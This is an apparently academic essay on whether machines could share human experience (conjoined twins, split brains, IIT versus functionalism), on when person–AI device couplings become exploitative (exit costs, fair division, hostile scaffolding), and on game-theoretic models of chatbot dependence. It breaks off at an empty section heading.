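Tatiana and Krista Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are conjoined at the head. A thin band of neural tissue connects their thalami, the brain regions that relay signals from most of the senses. In *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, Cochrane (2020) collects observers' reports that Tatiana can describe what Krista sees while her own eyes are covered, that Krista dislikes the taste of ketchup when Tatiana eats it, and that each can tell where somebody is touching the other.

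The evidence is limited. When Cochrane wrote, no thorough first-hand study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so he relied on documentaries and newspaper articles, especially Susan Dominus's *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* (2011). The family also says the girls coordinate silently, such as when one fetches a cup for the other, but the reporter in The Week's *A bond like no other* never saw this happen.

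When both girls feel a pain in Krista's arm, they may share one experience, or the signal may cross the bridge and produce a separate experience in each brain. Cochrane argues that neither their reports nor brain scans could settle this, because both explanations fit the same reports and much the same brain activity. In principle, researchers could alter the quality of one girl's pain and see whether the other's always changed with it, but they don't have such fine control over the brain, and the procedure would be far too invasive.

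Cochrane still thinks sharing is more likely. The brain has no single place where everything comes together to become conscious, so he infers that each part of an experience occurs where the brain processes it and usually isn't copied elsewhere. Both girls have access to important stages of pain processing, which take place in or before the thalamus. If the painful quality occurs in those stages, both girls feel the same single pain. Opponents can say that a pain becomes conscious only through wider brain activity, which the girls don't share. Cochrane answers that this activity may make the pain conscious without containing it, but he admits that sharing is impossible if consciousness consists entirely of integrating information across a whole brain.

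The twins' case makes shared experience more plausible between people than between a person and a machine. Each twin has a human brain, and nobody doubts that each is conscious. A decoder converts voltages into numbers and processes them elsewhere, so anything it felt would more naturally count as a second feeling with the same cause than as a shared one. Many people would say that it has only a representation of the feeling, as a seismograph has a trace of an earthquake. This is a fair description of today's decoders, but the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why some representations are felt and others aren't, since Hirstein thinks human perception consists of representations too.

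A more detailed recording of brain activity wouldn't necessarily let a machine share a person's experience. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine recording every nerve impulse in someone's brain during an experience and playing the impulses back into the same neurons, and ask whether the experience would return. If this is uncertain for the original neurons, we can't assume that a computer playing the recording would feel the experience.

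### Split brains and Watanabe's test

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. In the classic experiments on these patients, a patient would say that nothing had appeared on the left of the screen, while their left hand picked out the object shown there. Roger Sperry and others concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness.

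Later results complicated this. *Split brain* (2017) reports two patients who couldn't compare pictures across the midline but were aware of objects anywhere in view, whether they answered by voice or with either hand. In *Split-Brain* (2020), a joint review of the dispute, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether such a patient has one consciousness or two. The disagreement continued in March 2026 at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. Edward de Haan argued that the surgery splits perception without necessarily creating two conscious agents. Michael Miller described new German patients whose behaviour showed no sign of unified control on a version of the same task with eye tracking.

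Miller's group also found that a patient known as BT, who kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, had no signs of disconnection. In the university news article *New findings in split-brain science*, Fernandez (2025) took this to mean that minimal connections can "unify consciousness". That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers measured behaviour and coordinated brain activity. But the finding suggests that a link could integrate two systems without reproducing every connection between them, at least when the systems have been parts of one brain for decades.

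The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe thinks that outside observation can never show whether a machine is conscious. He writes in *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024) that we have to connect it to our own brain and see for ourselves. In his test, surgeons would replace one hemisphere with a mechanical one and link it to the remaining hemisphere through the fibres that normally connect the two. His University of Tokyo research page proposes cutting the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles and inserting a sheet of electrodes with contacts on both sides. A coating of biological tissue would encourage the cut fibres to grow onto the sheet, so that the device could read from and write to them.

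In Watanabe's proposed test, a machine replaces a person's right hemisphere, which handles the left half of the visual field. If the person sees both halves as a single scene, Watanabe concludes that consciousness has arisen in the machine and joined the person's own. Unlike a decoder's accuracy score, this result would bear directly on whether a machine can share human experience.

The obvious objection is that the mechanical hemisphere might be a very good visual prosthesis, with the remaining biological hemisphere producing the whole scene. A cochlear implant similarly gives its user new experiences without hearing anything itself. Watanabe responds in the talk abstract OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020) by assuming that an intact brain is a "master-master" system, in which each hemisphere generates its own half of visual consciousness. On that assumption, the biological hemisphere couldn't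 produce the missing half. Split-brain researchers dispute a similar point. Patients who can describe objects on both sides after surgery give some reason to doubt that the division is so neat, and a hemisphere might also reorganise to use its new input.

The person reporting the result may also be an unreliable witness, because the machine would write to their brain and might cause them to say, and even believe, that the scene was complete. A negative result would be hard to interpret too, since the interface might have failed.

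### A brain joined to a digital computer

Functionalism and integrated information theory (IIT) have different implications for whether such a system could be conscious, even if everyone agrees about how it behaves. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, meaning what its parts do and how they affect one another. *The Mind-Brain Relationship as a Mathematical Problem* calls this the majority opinion and draws the usual conclusion that the same computation in a machine would in principle also produce consciousness. IIT, which Giulio Tononi developed, holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical causes and effects. Its central quantity, Φ, measures how much causal power the system has as a whole beyond that of its parts. Some defenders of IIT conclude that AI on conventional computer hardware can't be conscious, however intelligent it becomes.

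Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, examines that conclusion with variations on a familiar thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons one at a time with digital devices that respond in exactly the same way. The person goes on talking and acting as before. A functionalist expects the experience to continue too. IIT's defenders have to say that it disappears at some stage, although the person still sincerely denies that anything has changed. Many people find this hard to believe, but their disbelief doesn't show that IIT is wrong. Shanahan doesn't reject IIT outright or champion functionalism.

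IIT assigns experience only to the system in which Φ reaches a maximum, and on the standard reading these systems can't overlap. At the 2026 symposium, Christof Koch said this means that at some point in split-brain surgery, cutting a few more fibres turns one mind into two. The same reasoning in reverse gives two possible results when a person is linked to a separate computer. If Φ stays highest in the brain alone, the person's experience remains theirs and the computer is outside it. If the link becomes so dense that Φ is highest in the combined system, a single new mind replaces the person's own. The person and the machine don't share a feeling in either case, so IIT also conflicts with Cochrane's account of the twins.

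Functionalism is more permissive about machine experience, but it doesn't by itself imply that a machine could share a human's experience. If a chip took over some of the brain's pain processing, a functionalist could say that the chip helped to produce the pain. The pain would still be the patient's, as it is when neurons do the processing. For the machine to have a pain of its own, it would need enough of the relevant functional organisation to count as a subject, and functionalists disagree about how much is enough.

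### A machine that avoids causing pain

A motorised brace could bend a patient's knee a little further each day after surgery. Electrodes would record the kind of brain activity that rose and fell with reported pain in earlier patients, and the brace would learn to avoid movements that increase it. If the readings match this patient's own pain ratings during movements the brace hasn't tried before, the claim that the readings predict the patient's pain holds.

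To test the causal claim, clinicians repeat a movement with the same angle and force but change how much it hurts, for example by distracting the patient. Suppose the patient reports less pain, the reading falls and the brace bends the knee further. Distraction might have changed the reading in some other way, so the clinicians try again with a painkiller, and then with a false warning that the movement will hurt. If the brace's response changes with the reported pain each time, then, assuming feelings have effects at all, the best explanation is that the pain itself affects what the brace does. In this sense the machine uses the patient's experience, and not just a signal that accompanies it.

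The clinicians would need to choose carefully which part of pain the brace tracks. Krista Hogan once said she had felt her sister's fall from a sledge but it hadn't hurt her, and researchers similarly distinguish the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. A brace that tracked only the sensation might stop when the patient felt something strongly but didn't mind it.

None of these tests shows whether the brace feels anything. Its controller represents the patient's pain as a number, and the learning process makes movements that increase this number less likely. According to IIT's defenders, a controller on an ordinary chip feels nothing. A functionalist would ask whether the number does what pain does in a person, such as seizing attention, disrupting other plans and leaving a memory that the person dreads. In a simple brace it does almost none of this, though in a much more complex machine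 it might. The brace would make the same movements whichever theory was true. If an engineer reversed the sign of the number, the learning process would make painful movements more likely, and the patient's pain would play just as large a causal role.

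## Arguments on what separates mutual benefit from exploitation

A machine that tracks a patient's pain could work for or against that patient. Biologists face a similar question about organisms that live together, and they answer it by comparing how each one does with the other to how it would do alone. Philosophers who study exploitation add that a person can be better off than they would be alone and still get an unfair deal.

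### Living together and living apart

To classify a relation between two species as mutualistic or exploitative, a biologist would ideally raise each species with and without the other under otherwise identical conditions, then count survivors and offspring. The classification depends only on the net effect. A fig, for example, loses some seeds to its wasp but benefits overall, because it would produce none without the wasp.

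An experiment can show whether a relation is mutualistic or parasitic only under the conditions tested. Many plants house fungi in their roots that supply phosphorus in return for sugar. In poor soil the plant usually gains. In heavily fertilised soil it can absorb enough phosphorus by itself. If it keeps feeding the fungus anyway, it can grow less than a plant without one. The relation has then moved from mutualism towards parasitism, though neither species has changed. Biologists describe the two as ends of a continuum.

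A bodily loop could move along the same continuum. Suppose a lorry driver wears a drowsiness monitor on night shifts and benefits when its alarm prevents a crash. The employer then notices that monitored drivers can stay on the road longer, and lengthens shifts until the drivers are as tired as they can be without setting off the alarm. The driver may now be worse off than with no monitor, even though neither the device nor the driver has changed.

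It's also unclear what "apart" means once the relation has changed a partner. Aphids carry bacteria that make nutrients missing from their diet, and if a researcher kills the bacteria with antibiotics, the aphids grow poorly and hardly reproduce. This shows that aphids need the bacteria now, but not that their ancestors would have done worse if they had never taken them in. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* opens with a human case, cigarettes, as a product that manufacturers refined in ways that harmfully changed the experience of taking nicotine. A smoker who lights up feels better than one who goes without, but much of what the cigarette relieves is a craving that earlier cigarettes produced. To find out whether smoking benefits anyone, we have to compare smokers with people who never started. Likewise, if users can no longer do without a device, we have to compare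 them with people who never used it.

### What keeps a mutualism stable

Each partner in a mutualism could often do better by taking more and giving less. Three mechanisms limit this cheating. With partner choice, the cheated party goes elsewhere. Reef fish visit smaller cleaner fish that eat their parasites, and a visitor that gets bitten can swim to another cleaner. With sanctions, the cheated party stays and cuts the other's rewards, as soybean plants do when they reduce the oxygen supply to root nodules whose bacteria provide no nitrogen. With shared reproduction, neither party can leave descendants without the other. Aphids pass their bacteria on to their young, so a strain that killed its host would die out with it.

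In the device market, buyers' choice between products resembles partner choice. It works if buyers can tell a good device from a bad one and can switch easily, but a feedback loop with the body makes both harder. A controller that has learned one person's responses over years is hard to replace, and changing an implant requires surgery.

People can also impose sanctions by stopping payment, suing, or switching the system off. Inga and colleagues want every user to keep the power to switch it off. But a sanction works only if it affects whoever makes the decisions. Switching off a wristband doesn't harm its software, as far as we know, and an operator with a million users will hardly notice the loss of one fee.

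The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks think this is already true of smartphones. According to *Smartphones*, a statement from Brown's university, ANU, evolution shows that a host needs to be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Phone users struggle with both because the exploitation is often hidden and they have handed over tasks such as memory and navigation to their phones. Brown and Brooks conclude in *The six-legged smart phone* that individual choice can't reliably restore a mutualistic relationship, since technology companies know far more than any user does. They favour collective measures: Australia's ban on social media for children, and limits on addictive features and on collecting and selling personal data.

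Bodily sensors would probably widen the gap in knowledge between operator and wearer, because the operator could see reactions the wearer doesn't notice. But they could also narrow it if wearers had full access to their own recordings. A wearer might discover, for example, that they sleep worse on nights they use the device, which is the sort of detection Brown has in mind.

Today's AI and its users have no equivalent of shared reproduction. When a user dies, the software continues on other people's devices, and the developer may still train the next version on the dead user's data. Shared ownership is probably the nearest substitute. If the users owned the company, it could not profit for long at their expense, although a majority of them could still treat the rest badly.

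### Three readings of benefit to the AI

Whether a person and an AI system form a mutualism depends on what counts as a gain for the AI. For example, a headband might play quiet sounds at night to deepen its wearer's sleep. The wearer would sleep better and pay a monthly fee, and the company would use the headband's recordings to improve its model.

| Meaning of "benefit to the AI" | What happens with the headband | Resulting relation |
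|---|---|---|
| The system's own welfare | Nothing, if the system feels nothing | Commensalism: the wearer gains and the AI is unaffected |
| The system's own welfare | It suffers, if it has feelings and the work is unpleasant | Parasitism, with the wearer as the parasite |
| Improvement or spread | The model gets more accurate and the company installs more copies | Mutualism |
| The operator's profit | The company earns more than it spends | Mutualism between wearer and company, with the AI as the company's tool |

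Welfare is the sense of benefit that matters morally for the AI itself, but nobody can apply it with confidence because there is no agreed test for machine experience. Spread is easier to count but is a poor guide to welfare. More than 20 billion chickens are alive because people eat them, and a great many live badly. "Improvement" is also ambiguous, since a company may count the headband's model as improved when it gets better at keeping subscribers.

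Whether the AI systems that spread are also the ones that benefit people depends on who controls the copying. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, which discusses a paper co-written by the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry, AI systems that could evolve would be less likely to cause catastrophes if people kept "breeder-like control" over them. A breeder decides which animals reproduce, so the traits that spread are those the breeder wants. Rainey (2023), in the magazine *Max Planck Research*, worries about AI systems that copy themselves and could spread beyond anyone's control. Selection among those systems would favour the ones that were best at getting copied, whether or not they benefited users.

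The profit reading is the only one an accountant could check, but it can give odd results. If the company sells headbands below cost for years, wearers gain at its investors' expense, which would make the wearers the parasites.

People could exploit the AI only if it has welfare, because exploitation in the moral sense requires somebody who can be wronged. Such a system would work without pay and could not leave. If its developer had trained it to express contentment, that contentment would be weak evidence of fair treatment, because the party that benefits would have produced it. The contentment of a human wearer whose mood a loop adjusts would be weak evidence for the same reason. An operator could in principle exploit both the AI and the wearer at once.

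On an older, neoclassical definition, an employer exploits any factor of production, including capital, by paying less for it than its marginal net product, meaning what one more unit of it adds to output. This definition doesn't require the exploited thing to have welfare, so a machine could be exploited without feeling anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) objects that moral argument, not a definition, should decide whether anyone can exploit capital.

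### How a deal can benefit both sides and be unfair

Most philosophers use "exploiting someone" to mean taking unfair advantage of them. Slavery is clearly wrong because it harms its victims outright. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer drew attention to a harder kind of case, in which the exploited person also gains. A traveller meets a hiker lost in the desert and sells her a bottle of water for $1,000. She values her life at more than that, so both are better off than if they had never met. But she is worse off than if she had paid a fair price, and most people think the seller exploits her.

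Suppose somebody wears a device that reads and adjusts their stress level. After all costs, the arrangement is worth £10 a month to the wearer and £90 a month to the operator. Without it, neither would gain anything. A biologist who accepted the operator as the second party would call this mutualism. Whether it's also exploitation depends on what a fair share would have been.

The simplest standard is equal division. The deal creates a surplus of 100, so each side should get 50, and the wearer gets 40 less than that. The desert case is a problem for this standard because, if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 per cent of the surplus by buying the water, and equal division would imply that she exploits the seller. A lopsided split is a reason to look more closely at a deal, but it doesn't by itself show that the deal is exploitative.

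Another standard, from bargaining theory, is John Nash's solution, the division that maximises the product of each party's gain over its fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. If x is the wearer's share out of 100 and both fallbacks are zero, the product is x(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50. But suppose that after a year the wearer's body has adapted to the device, so that leaving would put them at −20. In a renegotiation, the product would be (x + 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 40. The wearer's "rational" share has dropped by 10 because the operator's own device has weakened their position. Bargaining theory takes each side's fallback as given, however it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection with the example of a traveller who has to sell her phone cheaply after a burglary.

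Wertheimer's own standard is the price that would emerge in a competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. If several companies could make the stress device and would have to offer informed wearers 60 to attract them, then a wearer who gets 10 is probably getting less because they don't know what their data is worth. If only one company has the know-how, and well-informed customers would pay 90 for it, the same split might meet the standard. But nobody knows the competitive price of something like a year of stress recordings. The standard also needs limits, because some ignorance and pressure are harmless. Students pay a university because it knows more than they do, and it is fair to charge someone who forgot their lunch the normal price for a sandwich.

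#### What the exit cost allows

What the wearer loses by leaving matters more than how the gains were first split. Once the wearer depends on the device, the operator can raise its fee by 15, which puts the wearer at −5 and the operator at 105. The wearer is now worse off than if they had never started, but staying is still rational because leaving would put them at −20. The relation has changed from mutualism to parasitism without the wearer making an irrational choice. The operator could keep raising the fee until the total increase reached nearly 30, and it could still truthfully say that its customers gain from staying, because it would be comparing staying with leaving after its own product had made them dependent.

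John Locke described a simpler version in 1661. If anchors normally sell for £100, he argued, it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 just because he has to pay. Locke's merchant could see that the ship was in trouble, whereas the operator of a stress device could measure the wearer's distress and time its offers accordingly, and may have caused some of that distress.

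The best defence of such deals is the non-worseness claim. The operator would have done nothing wrong by not offering the device, and it's hard to see how a voluntary deal that benefits both parties and harms no outsider could be worse than that. Most exploitation theorists reject this claim, but it has some force against bans. Prohibiting the original deal would move the wearer from 10 to zero, which is a reason to improve the terms before forbidding the product. The claim doesn't cover the later stage, when the wearer is at −5 and worse off than if they had never started. Richard, in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, adds that refuting the non-worseness claim isn't enough to defeat defences of low wages, because they also rely on Wertheimer's idea that exploitation occurs when a defective market sets the price. An operator could likewise argue that its market works well.

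#### Groups, motives and illness

John Roemer's test applies to groups rather than single bargains. A group is exploited if it would do better by withdrawing from the larger society with a specified share of the assets, the others would do worse, and the others dominate it. One wearer who leaves with nothing ends up at −20. If all the wearers left together with a share of the recordings and the models trained on them, they might run the service themselves and do much better than 10. Under this test, whether they are exploited depends on which assets they may take, so the argument becomes one about who owns the data, which much of the disagreement already seems to be about.

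Benjamin Ferguson thinks unfairness is too common to be sufficient for exploitation, and adds the condition that the exploiter must believe, or at least ought to have believed, that the gains wrong the other party. Software without beliefs could then harm a wearer but not exploit them. A company that measured what wearers would lose by quitting and concealed it would be an exploiter, but a clinic that couldn't have foreseen the dependence would not be, even if its patient ended up at −20.

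Medical devices raise a further dispute, because their users are often vulnerable through illness. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, and a stroke isn't one. Robert Goodin replies that pressing one's advantage over a vulnerable person is wrong whatever made them vulnerable. Goodin's view seems to suit implants better, since a company can't excuse overcharging a paralysed patient by pointing out that it didn't cause the paralysis. But profiting from illness isn't exploitative in itself, just as a builder in Matt Zwolinski's example doesn't exploit a homeowner by charging the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down.

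### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

If people and AI reproduced together, as aphids and their bacteria do, neither could prosper for long by ruining the other. Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier suggested in 2025 that humans and AI could come to function as a single evolutionary individual, on which natural selection acts as a whole (article opening reprinted in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). In such a change, which biologists call a transition in individuality, units that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger unit, as when two ancient microbes merged into the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend.

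The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see. AI systems influence which partners people meet and which jobs they get. People train AI, which then shapes their behavior, and they rely on it for memory and decisions, which makes it harder to do without. If humans and AI eventually formed a single individual, humans might supply energy and reproduction while AI served as the information hub. The early signs are evidence of influence and dependence, which electricity also creates, but not yet of joint inheritance.

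Joint inheritance is the crucial requirement. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that children would have to inherit the interactions with AI that affect survival and reproduction, and that copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the children's would be enough. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out how the requirement might be met or missed:

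- A persistent AI system that never reproduces, like today's language models, could influence which people have children. It would not form a lineage with them.
- AI systems that reproduced independently could pair up with human families, as free-living microbes once paired up with hosts.
- Institutions could ensure that every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate, because the pair of human and AI would then have parents and offspring of its own.

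He also imagines businesses that store their routines in AI systems. An owner could copy such a system to a new site, where it would recruit staff, and the company would tend to keep the people who complied with the system.

Bodily coupling makes little difference to this argument. An implant that responds to its wearer a thousand times a second has no evolutionary future unless somebody passes on what it has learned to the wearer's children. A household chatbot could meet Rainey's requirement without being physically connected to anyone.

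There are reasons to doubt that the requirement will be met. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, says it remains unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could come under such a dynamic. One obstacle is that developers replace their models within months, while a human generation lasts decades, so a system derived from the parents' would be obsolete long before the child grew up. Rainey's best reply is that the rule of transmission matters, not the device, so there is still a lineage if accumulated information passes from parents to children through each upgrade. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, separately argues that a human–AI composite could be an evolutionary individual without being a cognitive one, meaning that it might evolve as a unit but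 have no mind of its own.

Rainey and Hochberg also differ in tone about what the transition would mean for people. Hochberg calls it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in earlier transitions the parts lost some autonomy but more stable forms of organisation emerged. Rainey's 2026 article is gloomier, suggesting that humans could end up like mitochondria. One of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, has lost most of its genes and is under the nucleus's control. Having created the AI would not protect humans, because selection on the combined entity does not depend on where its parts came from.

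Mitochondria are very successful in terms of spread, with copies in almost every complex cell on Earth. A human–AI lineage could be successful in the same sense while a person in it had a miserable life. Shared reproduction would stop either side from destroying the other, but it wouldn't guarantee that people fared well.

### Part of the mind, or someone else's instrument

The extended-mind view suggests a different reason for optimism. If a device is part of the person, there may be no second party to exploit them. Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025), in *Introduction*, distinguish the moderate claim that tools and surroundings contribute to thinking from the radical claim that they can be parts of a mind. The best-known example is Otto, a character Andy Clark and David Chalmers invented in 1998, who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Supporters argue, as functionalists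 do about consciousness, that if something counts as a memory because of what it does, it shouldn't matter whether it is inside the skull.

An implant that reads the brain and writes to it is a better candidate than a notebook for being part of a person's mind. *Human–Machine Symbiosis and the Hybrid Mind* (2022) calls a brain and a device that continually adapt to each other a "hybrid mind", and proposes treating it as a unit of analysis for ethics and law. This could help wearers, because tampering with the device would then be an injury to the person, and taking it away would be more like brain damage than repossession.

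Brown and Brooks think the extended-mind view is too generous to smartphones. They compare phones to head lice, which feed on human blood and give nothing useful in return. In the ScienceAlert version of their article, they argue that phones take our time, attention and personal information to benefit technology companies and advertisers. Their journal paper is more moderate. According to Downes (2025), they describe phones there as "symbiotic partners" that can bring both benefits and harms, and whose behaviour partly reflects the goals of the companies behind them.

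One could object that a phone isn't an organism and has no interests, and that most owners would say they gain from having one. Brown and Brooks can answer that the company benefits and the phone is its means. They also claim only that the relation is parasitic "at least some of the time". The same phone might help its owner find a hospital in the afternoon and keep them scrolling until two in the morning. To show that the phone is a parasite overall, they would still need to measure its net effect on the owner.

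Defenders of the extended mind can also reasonably reply that something can work against a person and still be part of their mind, as a compulsive thought does. So a device could be part of a person's mind and a company's tool at the same time. This reply preserves the view but makes it less reassuring, because an exploitative device is harder to give up when a person relies on it to remember things.

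Ryan Timms and David Spurrett's *Hostile Scaffolding* gives the more exact account. It uses "scaffolding" for external structure that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a map or a calendar. Scaffolding is hostile when it undermines the interests of the person doing the task and serves those of someone else, who must also have helped bring this about. If a time-planning app wastes your afternoon and a competitor wins your client, the app is merely bad unless the competitor contributed, for example by recommending it to you for that purpose.

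The main example is the casino. Modern casinos record every bet, how fast a player presses the button, when they take breaks and what they drink. In 2005 Harrah's planned a system to estimate how much each player could lose and still carry on. Shortly before a player reached this "pain point", a "Luck Ambassador" arrived with vouchers. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to subtler methods, such as sending credits directly to the machine. This is very close to a closed loop, because the casino reads the player's behaviour, infers a feeling and intervenes to keep the player gambling.

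The machines also mislead players. Anyone who watched the reels of an old mechanical slot machine could learn the rough odds. In newer machines, a random number generator decides the outcome, and the designers assign most of its possible results to losing positions on the reels the player sees. The patent for this method describes the aim as a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it offers.

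A casino could respond that its customers come voluntarily and regard their losses as the price of an evening out. Timms and Spurrett accept that many do, but claim that the interests of player and casino diverge on the narrower task of deciding whether to stop. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that manipulating shared resources is rarely profitable, because someone who prints a false underground map can't know who will read it or profit from their getting lost. This is true of maps, but a casino controls the whole room and tracks each player in it, and phone companies and app makers can follow people everywhere. Hostile scaffolding is worthwhile whenever it costs less to set up than it brings in.

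A bodily channel would make the pain point even easier to find, since an operator could measure signs of it instead of guessing from button presses. Timms and Spurrett mention smartwatches that track stress. These might help someone look after themselves, or an exploitative employer might use them to get more work out of staff. The reading could be equally accurate in both cases. A gambler could even wear a device that detected the approaching pain point and prompted them to go home. This loop would differ from the casino's in its target state.

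### Five tests

These arguments suggest five things to check in any coupling between a person and an AI system:

1. **Net benefit to the person.** Compare the person's life with the device, including any after-effects, with how it would have gone if they had never started. Where a good alternative exists, such as a drug, compare with that too.
2. **Who sets the target state.** Find out whether the person chose what the loop aims at and can change it. If the operator chose it, look for situations in which the two want different things, as when a gambler thinks of stopping.
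3. **Fair division of gains.** Ask whether an informed person with several suppliers to choose from would have accepted these terms. Count data and improved models among the operator's gains, as well as fees.
4. **Informed consent.** Check that the person knew what the device measures, what it changes, who profits and what leaving would cost. If the device can alter mood or judgement, ask for consent again when it is off, provided that switching it off is safe.
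5. **Ability to leave without loss.** Find out where the person would stand after stopping, compared with never having started. The operator may end the relation too, and some people have lost implants that they wanted to keep.

The stress device passes the first test at the original price but fails it after the fee rises by 15. It fails the fifth test at both prices because anyone who leaves ends up at −20. The 10–90 split is suspicious, but the figures alone aren't enough to tell whether the device passes the third test. Consent depends on whether the company told the wearer about the −20 before they signed.

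"Without loss" has to mean losing nothing beyond what the device provided, or every effective treatment would fail the test. A man whose tremor returns when his stimulator is switched off loses a great deal, but if the tremor is no worse than it was before surgery, he has lost only the device's benefit. The wearer of the stress device loses that benefit and 20 more. In practice, the two kinds of loss can be hard to tell apart, because the illness may have progressed since surgery and nobody knows how the man would have been without the implant.

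A device can also fail a test without exploiting anyone. A badly designed headband that ruins its wearer's sleep and bankrupts its maker fails on net benefit, but nobody has gained from it, fairly or unfairly. A loop could also leave its wearer much better off, with full consent and an easy exit, and still be exploitative if the operator kept far more than a fair market would allow. All five tests concern the human side. If an AI system turned out to have welfare, somebody would have to ask the same questions on its behalf, and the test of whether it can leave would be hard to apply because its operator owns the hardware it runs on.

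## Formal models and simulations of coupled people and machines

Several of these tests need a comparison that nobody can make directly, because someone who wears a device for five years can't also live those years without it. Researchers can simulate both versions in a computer model and change one condition at a time. The results depend heavily on the model's starting assumptions, which largely determined some of the most striking results in recent models of people coupled to AI.

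### A game between a user, an AI system and the world

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, model a person who can answer a question either by asking a chatbot, which is easy but unreliable, or by finding out from the surrounding world, which takes effort. They worry that the more the person relies on the chatbot, the harder it becomes to manage without it, so the person relies on it more. Meanwhile, the chatbot learns about the world through the person's prompts. The chatbot would then have gained information and the person would have lost a skill, which they call characteristic of a parasitic relationship. The channel in this model is text, but the same mathematics would apply to a bodily signal.

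They set this up as a stochastic game, in which the situation changes from round to round, partly by chance and partly in response to what the players do. The user has either good or limited knowledge of the task (s = 1 or 0), the machine runs on a stronger or weaker model (m = 1 or 0), and the environment is complex or simple (e = 1 or 0). In each round the user sends a prompt r and the machine returns a reply o. In the simplest version, the chance that the user has good knowledge in the next round is

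P(s′ = 1) = σ[ω₀ + ωₛs + o(ωₐr + ωₘm) + ωₑe + γₛso], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 per cent. Each weight ω sets the strength of one influence, and γₛ adds an effect that appears only when a knowledgeable user gets a reply. Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the weights to 2 for the user's present knowledge, 2 for the prompt, −1 for the machine and 1 for the environment. If ω₀ and γₛ are zero, the environment is simple, and r, o and m all equal 1, a user with limited knowledge has a σ(2 − 1), or 73 per cent, chance of being well informed in the next round. A user who is already well informed has a σ(3), or 95 per cent, chance.

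The simulated user doesn't know these probabilities and learns by trial and error with a standard method called Q-learning. For each action in each state, the program keeps a value Q that estimates the total future reward. After every round, it moves the value of the action it took part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. It then chooses between actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so it usually takes the higher-valued action but sometimes tries the other. Hu-Bolz and Stovold repeated each experiment 50 times and plotted the average and the spread.

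In one experiment the simulated user started with a false belief, giving the less useful action a Q value of 5 and the better one a Q value of 0, so at first it picked the worse action 99.3 per cent of the time. The 50 runs varied more than those with unbiased users, because some users unlearned the mistake sooner than others. In another experiment the reward for good knowledge was twice as large, and the user soon settled on one strategy and stopped exploring. Hu-Bolz and Stovold suggest that people who are satisfied with a chatbot's first answers may likewise stop asking. That may be true of people, but the simulation is weak evidence for it, because the selection rule produces this effect whatever the game is about. If the gap between two Q values doubles from 1 to 2, the rule raises the chance of the favoured action from 73 to 88 per cent.

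### Measuring which way information flows

Hu-Bolz and Stovold describe the results with three quantities from information theory, including entropy and mutual information. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information measures how much knowing the state of either the user or the machine reduces uncertainty about the state of the other. They use both to assess whether the user and the machine have merged into one "individual", which Krakauer and colleagues defined in 2020 as a system that carries information from its past into its future. When the machine strongly influenced the user and itself changed slowly, entropy fell while mutual information stayed high. Hu-Bolz and Stovold took this to mean that the user and the machine were acting as a cohesive unit.

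High mutual information doesn't mean that the influence is good for the user. In some runs, Hu-Bolz and Stovold made the user more dependent by setting the machine's weight to −4. Mutual information rose in these runs, even though a negative weight makes good knowledge less likely.

The third quantity, transfer entropy, adds a direction. The transfer entropy from X to Y is the amount by which X's present state improves a prediction of Y's next state, for someone who already knows Y's present state:

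T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ).

Suppose a woman flips a fair coin once a minute beside a machine that always displays her previous flip. Someone who sees only the current display has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. Someone who also sees her latest flip has none, so the transfer entropy from her to the machine is 1 − 0 = 1 bit per flip. Her next flip is also uncertain by 1 bit, and seeing the display doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from the machine to her is 1 − 1 = 0. Information flows only from the woman to the machine, and she loses nothing, because her coin would land the same way if the machine were unplugged.

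Whether she gains or loses depends on how the record is used. If she is testing whether the coin is fair, the machine saves her writing down the results. If she uses the last flip of the day to decide whether to go out that evening, and the machine's owner sells the record to a burglar, she may lose a great deal. The transfer entropies are 1 and 0 in both cases, so a one-way flow of information doesn't by itself prove parasitism. A two-way flow doesn't prove mutual benefit either, since a casino tracks its players and they react to its machines, but they can still lose their savings.

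### The "parasite" run

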